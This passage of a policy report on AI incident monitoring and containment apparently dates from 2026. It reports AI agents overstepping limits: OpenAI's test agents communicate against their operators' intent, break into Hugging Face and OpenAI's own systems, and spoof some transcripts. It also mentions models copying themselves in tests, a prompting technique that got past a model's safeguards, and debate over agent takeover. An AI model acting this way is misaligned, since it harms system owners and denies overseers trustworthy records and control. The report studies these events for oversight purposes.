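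The US government made a stronger claim in September, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that American companies use distillation too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

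The accusations against Moonshot's Kimi K3 show how much timing matters. In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing technology from American models including Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so these dates are good evidence that K3 did not get most of its abilities from Fable 5. They don't rule out a short final round of training on Fable 5's answers, or earlier distillation from other models.

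OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of a separate campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, the campaign also began on 1 July but peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release. Answers collected during the peak could only have helped a later model. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) notes that OpenAI couldn't tell whether all the people involved belonged to one group. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture.

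The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that distillation isn't illegal. It reports that Chinese officials told American officials in July that they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. American companies have tried to block distillation themselves. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said these efforts had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. If that is true, it is stronger evidence of dependence than a count of exchanges, because losing access to American models' answers would do little to slow a company that didn't use them.

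Outsiders can't check Anthropic's records, and the company used the same announcement to argue for export controls, which would hold back its Chinese rivals. An agency could inspect the records confidentially, test the models and publish a graded finding, much as the CDC distinguishes probable cases from confirmed ones. It should give separate grades to the evidence that a company collected answers and the evidence that a particular model was trained on them.

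### Signed records of training

A developer could prepare for such disputes by keeping a signed record of training. At regular intervals, it would save the model's weights and compute hashes of the weights, the data and the code. It would then sign the hashes with a secret digital key and publish them with the date. The signature would show who made the record and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was true. An auditor would check the record by repeating the training from one set of saved weights and seeing whether the result came close to the next set.

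If a share q of the stretches is false and the auditor checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the stretches were false, 300 checks would find one about 95% of the time. But a developer who secretly started from Qwen's weights would need to fake only one stretch, the jump from random numbers to a working model. The auditor should therefore always check the beginning and look for unusually large changes later. A record like this could have shown whether HonestAGI's accusation against Huawei was right.

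Open training projects could easily comply. Covenant AI has already published intermediate versions of its model. A rough calculation from the training run's settings gives about 93,000 uploads of 2 gigabytes each, so a complete set would take less than 200 terabytes. Large companies might comply to win cautious customers or to answer accusations, if only an auditor saw their data. A company that had broken a rival's terms by distilling the rival's model would be much less willing. It could also keep an accurate record that hid the distillation, because the hash of a data file doesn't show where the answers in it came from.

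### Mandatory declaration of parents

Most people who make derivatives don't have time for signed records, but they could name the parent model. The law could require large download sites to refuse any upload that leaves the parent field blank, while accepting "none" or "unknown". If 90% of developers then named the parent correctly, the full line back to a great-grandparent would be on record in 0.9³, or 73%, of cases, compared with 6.4% before.

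Most hobbyists would probably comply, since they have little to hide and users like to know what a model is based on. Someone who had removed a model's safeguards so that criminals could use it could lie or upload it elsewhere. A company that had promised its government a home-grown model but started from a competitor's weights would also have a strong reason to lie.

The form should ask about teachers as well as parents, or it would miss F. Companies would resist this because an honest answer could reveal a breach of contract. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that most leading providers of closed models forbid others to distil them. The agency would get more honest answers if it promised to keep teachers' names confidential, including from the teachers' owners. Even then, a company that expected sanctions would probably stay quiet.

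### Identifiers tied to a responsible person

Neither remedy reveals who is running a model. In the newsletter AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that operators register their AI agents with an independent registry, which would record the person or company legally responsible for each one. Each agent would then carry an identifier, like a car's number plate. A bank dealing with an agent could confirm that it was registered, and could ask for more information before a risky transaction. If the agent caused harm, investigators could use a legal process to find out who was responsible.

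The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, including an "agent bill of materials" listing the models it used and the tests they had passed. The record would have to include every change of model, as with the identifiers proposed for federal agents. Hadfield and colleagues also want the system to track agents that operators copy, split or merge.

They call the codes "pairwise" pseudonymous identifiers, which usually means each organisation sees a different code for the same agent. This protects privacy, because two shops can't match their records on a customer's agent. But the victims of the invoice fraud couldn't discover by themselves that they had dealt with the same agent. The registry could see this, so an AI agency would need a legal way to ask it.

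Hadfield and colleagues propose starting with voluntary adoption by industry and say their plan needs no new law or government body. Companies that run shopping or banking agents would probably join, since an identifier would help other businesses trust them. Criminals would stay out, register under stolen names or pretend to be human. The invoice fraud needs only email, which nobody is likely to restrict to registered agents. An agent that breaks into a server, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, doesn't present an identifier.

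Identifiers would therefore work best where an agent needs something from a company that can refuse. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter checks for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials. An unregistered agent would find it harder to rent the computers it needed in order to spread, though it could still use its operator's own machines. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that agents shut out of ordinary banking might turn to cryptocurrencies, where no bank checks who the customer is.

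## Estimating spread from incomplete reports

An agency that can name a model and trace its origin still has to find out whether the harm from it is growing. It can't tell from the number of reports alone, because that number depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

If reports about model C double, C may have become twice as dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or journalists may have begun to cover incidents they used to ignore. Health agencies had the same difficulty with COVID-19, when wider testing could raise the number of known cases even if infections held steady.

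Most incidents probably never reach a public database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* lists six hurdles. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it, and the database's editors then have to find the report and accept it as relevant. If 80% of the incidents that reached each hurdle cleared it, only 26% would clear all six. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that databases also favour sudden, shocking events over slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot.

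Estimates of spread also depend on counting rules. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records involving AI agents and counts a campaign once however many victims it has, so the invoice fraud would add a single record. In its main group of records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about agents that need a person's approval. This difference doesn't show that autonomy is dangerous, because the two sets contain different kinds of records. All but two of the records about approval-based agents describe flaws that somebody found or demonstrated, while 33 of those about autonomous agents describe attacks or accidents in actual use.

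### Correcting for delay, use and attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts disease-surveillance methods to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mainly from news stories. The paper applies up to three corrections before assessing whether a type of harm is spreading.

They start with delay. Some reports arrive months after the event, so recent months always look quieter than they were. The correction is

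estimated incidents = known incidents / share of reports that normally arrive by now

Suppose an agency knows of 12 incidents from last month, and 40% of reports normally arrive by this point. The estimated total is 12 / 0.4 = 30. This estimate is rough because, if each incident had a 40% chance of being known by now, anything from about 19 to 47 incidents could plausibly have produced 12 reports. The correction also assumes that people report as slowly as they used to. If a new law had raised the share to 60%, the right estimate would be 20, and an agency still using 40% would mistake faster reporting for a surge in incidents.

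The agency then divides by exposure, the amount of use. Suppose it compares last month with a month a year ago, for which all reports have arrived.

| | A year ago | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Known incidents | 15 | 12 |
| Share of reports normally in by now | 100% | 40% |
| Estimated incidents | 15 | 30 |
| Hours of use | 1 million | 3 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 15 | 10 |

The raw count fell by a fifth, the corrected count doubled, and the rate fell by a third. But last month's corrected count could be as low as 19 or as high as 47, which puts the rate between about 6 and 16 per million hours, so the agency couldn't be sure the rate had fallen. Either way, it would have about twice as many incidents to deal with.

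*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, it estimates 12 million conversations and 4 million bad responses. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, but the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The fall in the rate comes entirely from figures OpenAI published about its own models, which the estimate applies to every company's chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, the paper gives only a 59% probability that use grew while the rate fell.

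The last correction accounts for attention, which Abraham and colleagues measure using Google Trends data on how often people search for a term. They use a regression to estimate how many incidents to expect in a month, given the exposure, the searches and a smooth trend over time, then look at how far the actual count is above or below that estimate. In their study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, a rise of about 24 points on Google's 100-point search scale was associated with 88% more incidents, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.121).

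This correction can remove the effect of real danger from the estimate along with the effect of publicity, because people search more after a terrible incident. Attention to a subject and coverage of each incident can also move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, suggests that the AI Incident Database may be missing a growing share of incidents as failures become too routine to make the news.

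### Sorting incidents into six phases

Abraham and colleagues then assign each month to one of six phases. They score the month by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for the whole series, and call the trend rising if the slope over three months exceeds 0.05. The table gives their rules for self-driving cars and the number of months in each phase.

| Phase | Meaning | Score and trend | Months |
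|---|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No known incidents, perhaps because nobody has looked | No incidents | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a low rate | Below −0.3, rising | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | Any score, rising | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate | 0.3 or above, not rising | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate and milder harm, because controls work | −0.3 to 0.3, not rising | 26 |
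| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, because controls work | Below −0.3, not rising | 0 |

The phases are meant to guide action. An agency might only monitor a harm during rare occurrence, but send investigators during rapid expansion. However, the rules don't require any controls to exist before a harm counts as mitigated, so a harm would qualify even if reports of it fell only because journalists lost interest.

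Abraham and colleagues use two statistical methods to find out when a series moved from one pattern to another. One of them, a hidden Markov model, treats the level of danger as a state that nobody can observe directly. Each state tends to produce a certain number of incidents a month, and there is a fixed chance every month of switching to another state. The model calculates the probability of each state from the counts. Suppose that incidents happen independently, that a calm state averages one a month and a crisis averages five, and that the chance of switching is 10%. If a month with four incidents follows one that was certainly calm, the probability of a crisis is 56%. If the next month also has four, the probability rises to 93%.

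A change-point method estimates when the average shifted. It divides the months into periods and chooses the division with the lowest total, which is the sum of the squared differences between each month's count and its period's average, plus a penalty for each split. For the counts 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, a single period has an average of 3 and a total of 24. Splitting it in the middle reduces the squared differences to zero, so the method makes the split if the penalty is below 24. Lowering the penalty makes the method report more shifts, including smaller ones.

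### Self-driving cars and the California records

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check these methods. The AI Incident Database listed 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 media reports about them. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the 128 months had no recorded incident. But California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and, each year, how many miles the cars drove themselves.

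The data were too limited for the hidden Markov model. Monthly counts took only five values, from 0 to 4, and the model had six states, so it assigned roughly one state to each value. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept six states to match the six phases. The model is therefore not evidence that six is the right number.

They compared the database with the state's collision records from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months, although those dates span only 74.) The correlation between the two was 0.123, and allowing for a two-month delay in the news raised it only to 0.199, which wasn't statistically significant. When they sorted both series into phases, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance, was

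κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The change-point method found three shifts in the database and five in the collision records, and only two of the dates matched.

The driverless-car company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But its average in the database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the suspension attracted so much coverage. An agency that relied on the news would have concluded that the danger was rising just after Cruise took its cars off the road.

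The comparison is a little unfair to the database, since the state's records include minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that rarely make the news. The phases for the collision records also come from the same rules, applied to collisions rather than collisions per mile, so they aren't an independent measure of the true phase. Even so, the database can't show how often these cars crash.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents and the mileage records show 23.4 million miles driven, which gives a rough rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate drifted down. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the incidents. This is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The calculation also divides incidents from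 several states by miles driven in California alone.

The classification changed to rapid expansion after fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018, and returned to normal within 6 to 12 months each time. It also labeled February 2025, the last month in the data, as rapid expansion, based on about four incidents.

### Deepfakes

There is no official record of deepfakes to check the database against. Abraham and colleagues introduce their study as one of fraud, but their data include every kind of deepfake incident. They cover 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025. Since 2021, half of the incidents have reached the database within about a day.

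Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers measured exposure by the popularity of eight free programs for making them. They counted each program's stars on GitHub, which are a kind of public bookmark, and halved the value of a star every 24 months to allow for old software falling out of use.

After the corrections, the change-point method found a lasting rise in March 2022. The database gained 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before then and 6.5 a month afterwards. Abraham and colleagues used three simpler phases here. They classed the first 60 months as dormant and the remaining 43 as endemic and unmitigated, with no outbreak in between. They link the rise to the release of easy-to-use face-swapping programs such as Roop, but they write in their appendix that Roop set off a boom in 2023, too late to explain a rise in March 2022.

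The change from low to high appeared in most of the researchers' checks, but the labels varied. Under the original six phases, the same 43 months count as endemic and *mitigated*. With a lower penalty, the method treats February to September 2025 as a separate period. That period had 13.2 incidents a month, the most of any, yet the rules class it as rare and mitigated because the programs had collected so many stars by then that the rate relative to stars looked low. Forecasts for the following year also varied, from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month depending on the model.

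Abraham and colleagues also looked for effects of 22 laws and policies. They found a significant fall in risk after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020 and none after the EU AI Act, and they conclude that measures work if they reach the platforms people use. They may be right, but their evidence is very weak because they compared the three months before each policy with the three months after. At 0.3 incidents a month, three months in 2020 would contain about one incident.

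### Leaving the decision to experts

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone can't determine which phase a harm has reached. The database doesn't record how much people use a system, and its counts reflect publicity as well as the number of events. Knowing the phase also doesn't establish whether anyone can respond. Uber could take its whole fleet off the road after the 2018 death, but nobody can recall a deepfake program that thousands of strangers have copied. They would therefore have a panel of people who know the technology use the statistics to declare the phase.

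They demonstrate the idea themselves with the self-driving cars. They set aside the Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising those cars, and concentrated on California. There they picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022 and its departure in October 2023 as the moments when the number of cars on the road changed most. The reasoning is sensible, but as they acknowledge, it identifies changes in exposure, not in how safely each car drives. They also had the collision records when they chose these dates, and they report no trial with an actual panel.

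A fair trial would be easy to arrange. Several experts would each receive the news reports without the collision records, choose a phase for every quarter and explain their choice. Cohen's kappa would measure their agreement with one another and with phases based on collisions per mile. If the experts couldn't agree about cars, an agency should hesitate to trust a panel on AI agents, for which it has much less data.

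Official declarations would need that kind of testing because people take them seriously. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### Measuring the use of a model lineage

Use of self-driving cars can be measured in miles driven. The nearest equivalents for an AI model are downloads, tokens and hours run, and each can be misleading. Suppose the agency wants to compare models C and D from the invented family over one month.

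| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 10 |
| Downloads | 300,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens produced | 60 billion | 40 billion |
| Hours run | 3 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per 10,000 downloads | 1 | 5 |
| Incidents per billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Incidents per million hours | 10 | 10 |

D looks five times as dangerous as C per download, half as dangerous per token and equally dangerous per hour.

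Downloads are the easiest to count, since the sites publish them. But one person may download C and never open it, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. Automated systems may also download the same file every time a server restarts. Tokens better reflect how much work a model does, and hosting companies already count them for billing. However, a wordy model will look safer than a concise one with the same number of incidents, because its incidents are divided by more tokens. Hours run are misleading if one copy serves a thousand agents at once, or if an agent sits idle all night waiting for an email. Outsiders can't measure tokens or hours on private machines, so a lineage with open weights would appear to have less use, and a higher rate of incidents, than it really does.

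The agency should choose a measure of spread that fits the harm. For self-harm, it could count conversations on the subject. For damage by coding agents, it could count the tasks in which an agent could change or delete files. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting such figures from the organisations that run the systems, along with records of failures that staff caught in time. For open-weight models, the agency could survey a sample of users and companies.

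None of these measures works well for crime. C might write a billion honest emails for every fraudulent invoice, and if honest use doubled while the amount of fraud stayed the same, the rate of fraud would halve. The right exposure would be the number of attempted frauds, but criminals don't declare their attempts and the failed ones often go unreported. For this reason, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. It counts "unclassifiable" as a legitimate result, and an agency should be willing to publish that result.

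Incident counts are also hard to compare between lineages from different countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclosed to investors, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If half of the incidents involving an American lineage reached a database but only a fifth of those involving Qwen did, the American lineage would appear to have 2.5 times the incident rate even if the true rates were equal. Comparing a lineage with its own past is safer, because the reporting bias cancels out if it stays constant.

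### Recording outputs instead of incidents

*Toward AI epidemiology* avoids much of this trouble by collecting data from ordinary use. When a doctor or a loan officer consults an AI system, software would record the question, the recommendation and the reasons. A second AI model, from a different developer's family, would assess how much harm a wrong answer could do, whether the recommendation follows the institution's policy and whether evidence supports the reasons. The last two of the record's eight fields would show whether the human expert rejected the advice and what they chose instead.

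Records kept by organizations that use a model have a great advantage over incident reports because they show total use as well as problems. If a hospital records 10,000 recommendations from a model and 300 contradict its policy, the rate is 3%, regardless of how much press coverage hospitals get. The hospital could also notice a bad pattern before it hurt a patient, whereas an incident database records harm only after it happens.

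So far the only evidence is a small test of the grading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients, each with one plan from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. It graded every plan twice and gave the same policy grade 84% of the time and the same evidence grade 81%. The specialists scored best on policy. On evidence, GPT-4 averaged 2.11 out of 3, while the specialists and GPT-3.5 both averaged 1.95. The specialists probably scored below GPT-4 because Gemini checked every plan against a single guideline and much of their reasoning drew on knowledge outside it, not because they knew less. The grades were fairly consistent, but nobody has yet shown that a low grade predicts harm to patients.

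The method also needs written policies to grade against and an accountable expert to review the output. A hospital that uses B could meet those conditions, and an agency could ask it to share its totals and the model's name. The operator behind the invoice fraud would never install the software, so the agency would still depend on victims and hosting companies to report that kind of harm.

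## Containing a dangerous model or agent

An agency with good evidence that a model is causing harm has to choose a response, ranging from a warning to cutting computers off from the network. More severe responses can stop more harm, but they also affect more people who have done nothing wrong. The table lists six responses from mildest to most severe, with the speed of each and its legal basis in the United States. Most of the speeds are rough estimates.

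| Response | Who can act | Authority | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The agency, the developer or a download site | None needed | Hours | May tell criminals which model to use |
| Safeguard update | The company hosting the model | Its control of the service | Hours to weeks | Blocks some honest requests |
| Withdrawal of access | The host, or the Commerce Department as in June 2026 | Terms of service, or export-control law (disputed) | Hours | Every user loses the model |
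| Removal from repositories | The download site | Terms of service or a court order | Hours | Honest developers lose the file, while existing copies remain |
| Denial of computing power | Cloud companies | Customer contracts or a court order | Minutes for one account, days across many companies | May stop innocent customers' work |
| Network isolation | The machines' owner, or a government for a whole region | Ownership, or emergency powers | Minutes for one machine, unknown for a country | Ranges from lost work to the loss of essential services |

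A warning is most useful when people can act on it. If the agency finds that model A can exploit a flaw in hospital software, it should tell users of A, B, C and D what the models can do, and also tell hospitals to install the fix. The fix might stop a criminal who chose D for that ability and wouldn't be deterred by a warning.

Only a company that hosts a model can update the model's safeguards for every user. Filters make mistakes, so they also block some legitimate requests. If a host handles 10 million legitimate coding requests a day and a stricter filter wrongly blocks another 0.2% of them, 20,000 more requests fail every day.

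Cloud companies can cut off an agent's computing power by suspending its operator's account. In the invoice fraud, that would stop the 300 agents on C if they ran on rented computers, but it wouldn't stop the 50 on F if the operator ran them at home. The cloud company should first save the agents' instructions, their logs and the hash of their model, because a shutdown can destroy evidence that investigators need. But during an attack on a hospital, it would be better to shut the agents down immediately, even if some evidence is lost.

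Any organisation can unplug its own machines, but isolating a whole country is much harder. A US law from 1934 lets the President close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether courts would let a President use it against a runaway AI agent on the internet.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model file runs without a connection to its developer. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't switch it off and may not know who has it. Suppose that 20,000 people have downloaded D and that 99% of them delete it when the agency asks. That leaves 200 copies, and any of their owners can upload it again. A download site can block exact copies by their hash, but not altered ones. A provenance test on new uploads would catch more of the altered copies, but would also raise some false alarms.

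Removing the file is still worth doing because it stops casual users from finding D and automated systems from fetching it whenever a server restarts. The site could leave a notice explaining the removal to anyone who follows an old link. Companies that run D for customers could stop offering it, and the developer could publish a repaired version. Most honest users would probably switch to that version, but the criminals wouldn't, so the agency would still have to get their likely targets to install fixes.

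Larger models are also easier to contain because they need more hardware. A model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so running it at full precision requires expensive hardware, which is easier to monitor than a laptop. Compression weakens this protection by reducing the memory needed, as it did when somebody compressed B into C.

### What malware response teams achieved

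Two malware outbreaks show how much a response team can do without any power to give orders. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It infected several thousand computers, about a tenth of the network by a common estimate. University researchers found fixes within about a day, but some administrators had disconnected their machines for safety, so they did not receive the emails explaining what to do. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a permanent coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.

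CERT/CC gives researchers one place to report a software flaw and gives the software's maker time to fix it. It normally publishes the flaw after 45 days even if the maker has no fix, so a company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report. However, CERT/CC can't make anybody install a fix.

In October 2008, Microsoft fixed the flaw that the Conficker worm would exploit about a month later, but the worm still infected millions of Windows computers. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses every day and checked them for instructions. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. The group worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses before the worm's creators could. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 top-level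 domains, most of them national. The group persuaded registries around the world to help block them.

The group largely kept the authors from sending orders through those addresses. But later versions also used direct connections between infected computers, which the group couldn't block. It didn't clean the computers either, and millions were still infected years later.

The group succeeded where it controlled something the worm needed. Companies that host models have similar control over OpenClaw agents that use those models, but not over an agent with its own copy of an open model.

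### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw both.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. In *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, Demir (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Axios that officials contacted Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The source said that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved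 it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that a letter from the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department made the decision without formally consulting other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, head of its export-control bureau (BIS), told a congressional committee that this kind of letter needed no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI, the department's testing centre, handled such assessments.

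Anthropic's own tests suggest that the withdrawal kept little from attackers. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but security experts also argued in an open letter that other models had similar abilities, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders couldn't judge whether officials knew of something worse.

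Anthropic helped end the dispute by training a new filter. It says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks ordinary coding requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, so users still get an answer. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

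The government issued a binding order less than four and a half hours after a phone call, and took 18 days to lift it. Anthropic said the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the security experts complained the order put defenders at a disadvantage, and that other critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. If Anthropic's account of the danger is right, the government could have asked for the new filter and left both models running in the meantime.

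The legal basis was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence to export something. American law also counts releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a rival with enough answers could distil the model. Harvard Law Review considers this a stretch, because BIS itself has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release.

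The same rules exempt software that is already widely available. An agency that relied on them might therefore have the least authority over open-weight models, which are also the hardest to contain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, but points out that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may have no alternative to such private orders. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process.

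A published severity scale would make such decisions easier to predict. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do that existing tools don't?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little work does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can somebody find or obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria, which would favor a safeguard update. A technique that scored high on all four could justify withdrawing the model within hours. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The agency should set the thresholds itself, because companies that sell models would benefit from high ones.

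### The attack on Hugging Face

A month later, the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and the company didn't know for more than a week. The table draws on CyberScoop, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
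|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes tests of its models' hacking abilities |
| 11 | Its agents break into Hugging Face, which ends the attack two days after detecting it |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told the police, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacts it to ask about the effects |
| 19 | OpenAI discovers an attack on its own internal systems, links it to the tests and starts cancelling stolen passwords and keys |
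| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some more, learns that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are the same |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff evidently weren't watching closely enough to notice.

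Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, so a victim can contain an intrusion before knowing who the attacker is. It used a Chinese open-weight model in its response, which is a reason for an agency to hesitate before restricting such models broadly. But a victim can protect only its own systems. Until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, nobody could be sure that they weren't also attacking someone else.

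An agency might have shortened that period. On 16 July, it could have asked the few companies capable of running such agents to check their recent tests. OpenAI read about the attack that day but took four days to make the connection, perhaps because it had no particular reason to suspect itself. A direct question from an agency, with the times and internet addresses of the attack, would have been harder to overlook.

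OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could investigate. OpenAI (2026) said that its board's safety committee would oversee the review, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. It brought in two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore left out the following week, when OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents.

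Six days is also little time to examine evidence this difficult. According to noze, the investigators found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an agent's own record isn't reliable proof of what it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour back to the training that caused it. That could take months, so METR also suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. Early accounts will contain mistakes. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and three days later corrected what it had said about other organisations' part in the incident, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An agency should still publish early, say how sure it is and date each correction.

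### Whether ordinary security is enough

Many security professionals think established precautions can control AI agents, and *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several of them. Matt Hartman, formerly of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and looking for unusual behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objects that the chief executive doesn't explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

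The Hugging Face attack mostly supports them. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable alarm but hadn't connected it to its research systems, which is an ordinary security failure with a standard fix.

Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance of Anthropic's best models copying themselves and running in the wild, because they need machines found almost only in data centres. This is a good argument about the largest models, but it doesn't cover smaller ones, such as the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests. An agent can also do damage without copying its model anywhere, as long as it can reach the internet from the computers it already runs on.

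One of the investigators of the July attack is much more worried, describing it on the blog Planned Obsolescence as "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. RAND's study of loss-of-control preparedness falls between these views. It calls firewalls, malware detection and similar tools essential but says they may not be enough, since containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The incidents of 2026 give an agency good reason to insist on ordinary security first, but they can't show how well it would work against a more capable system that was trying to hide.

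### Plans for loss of control

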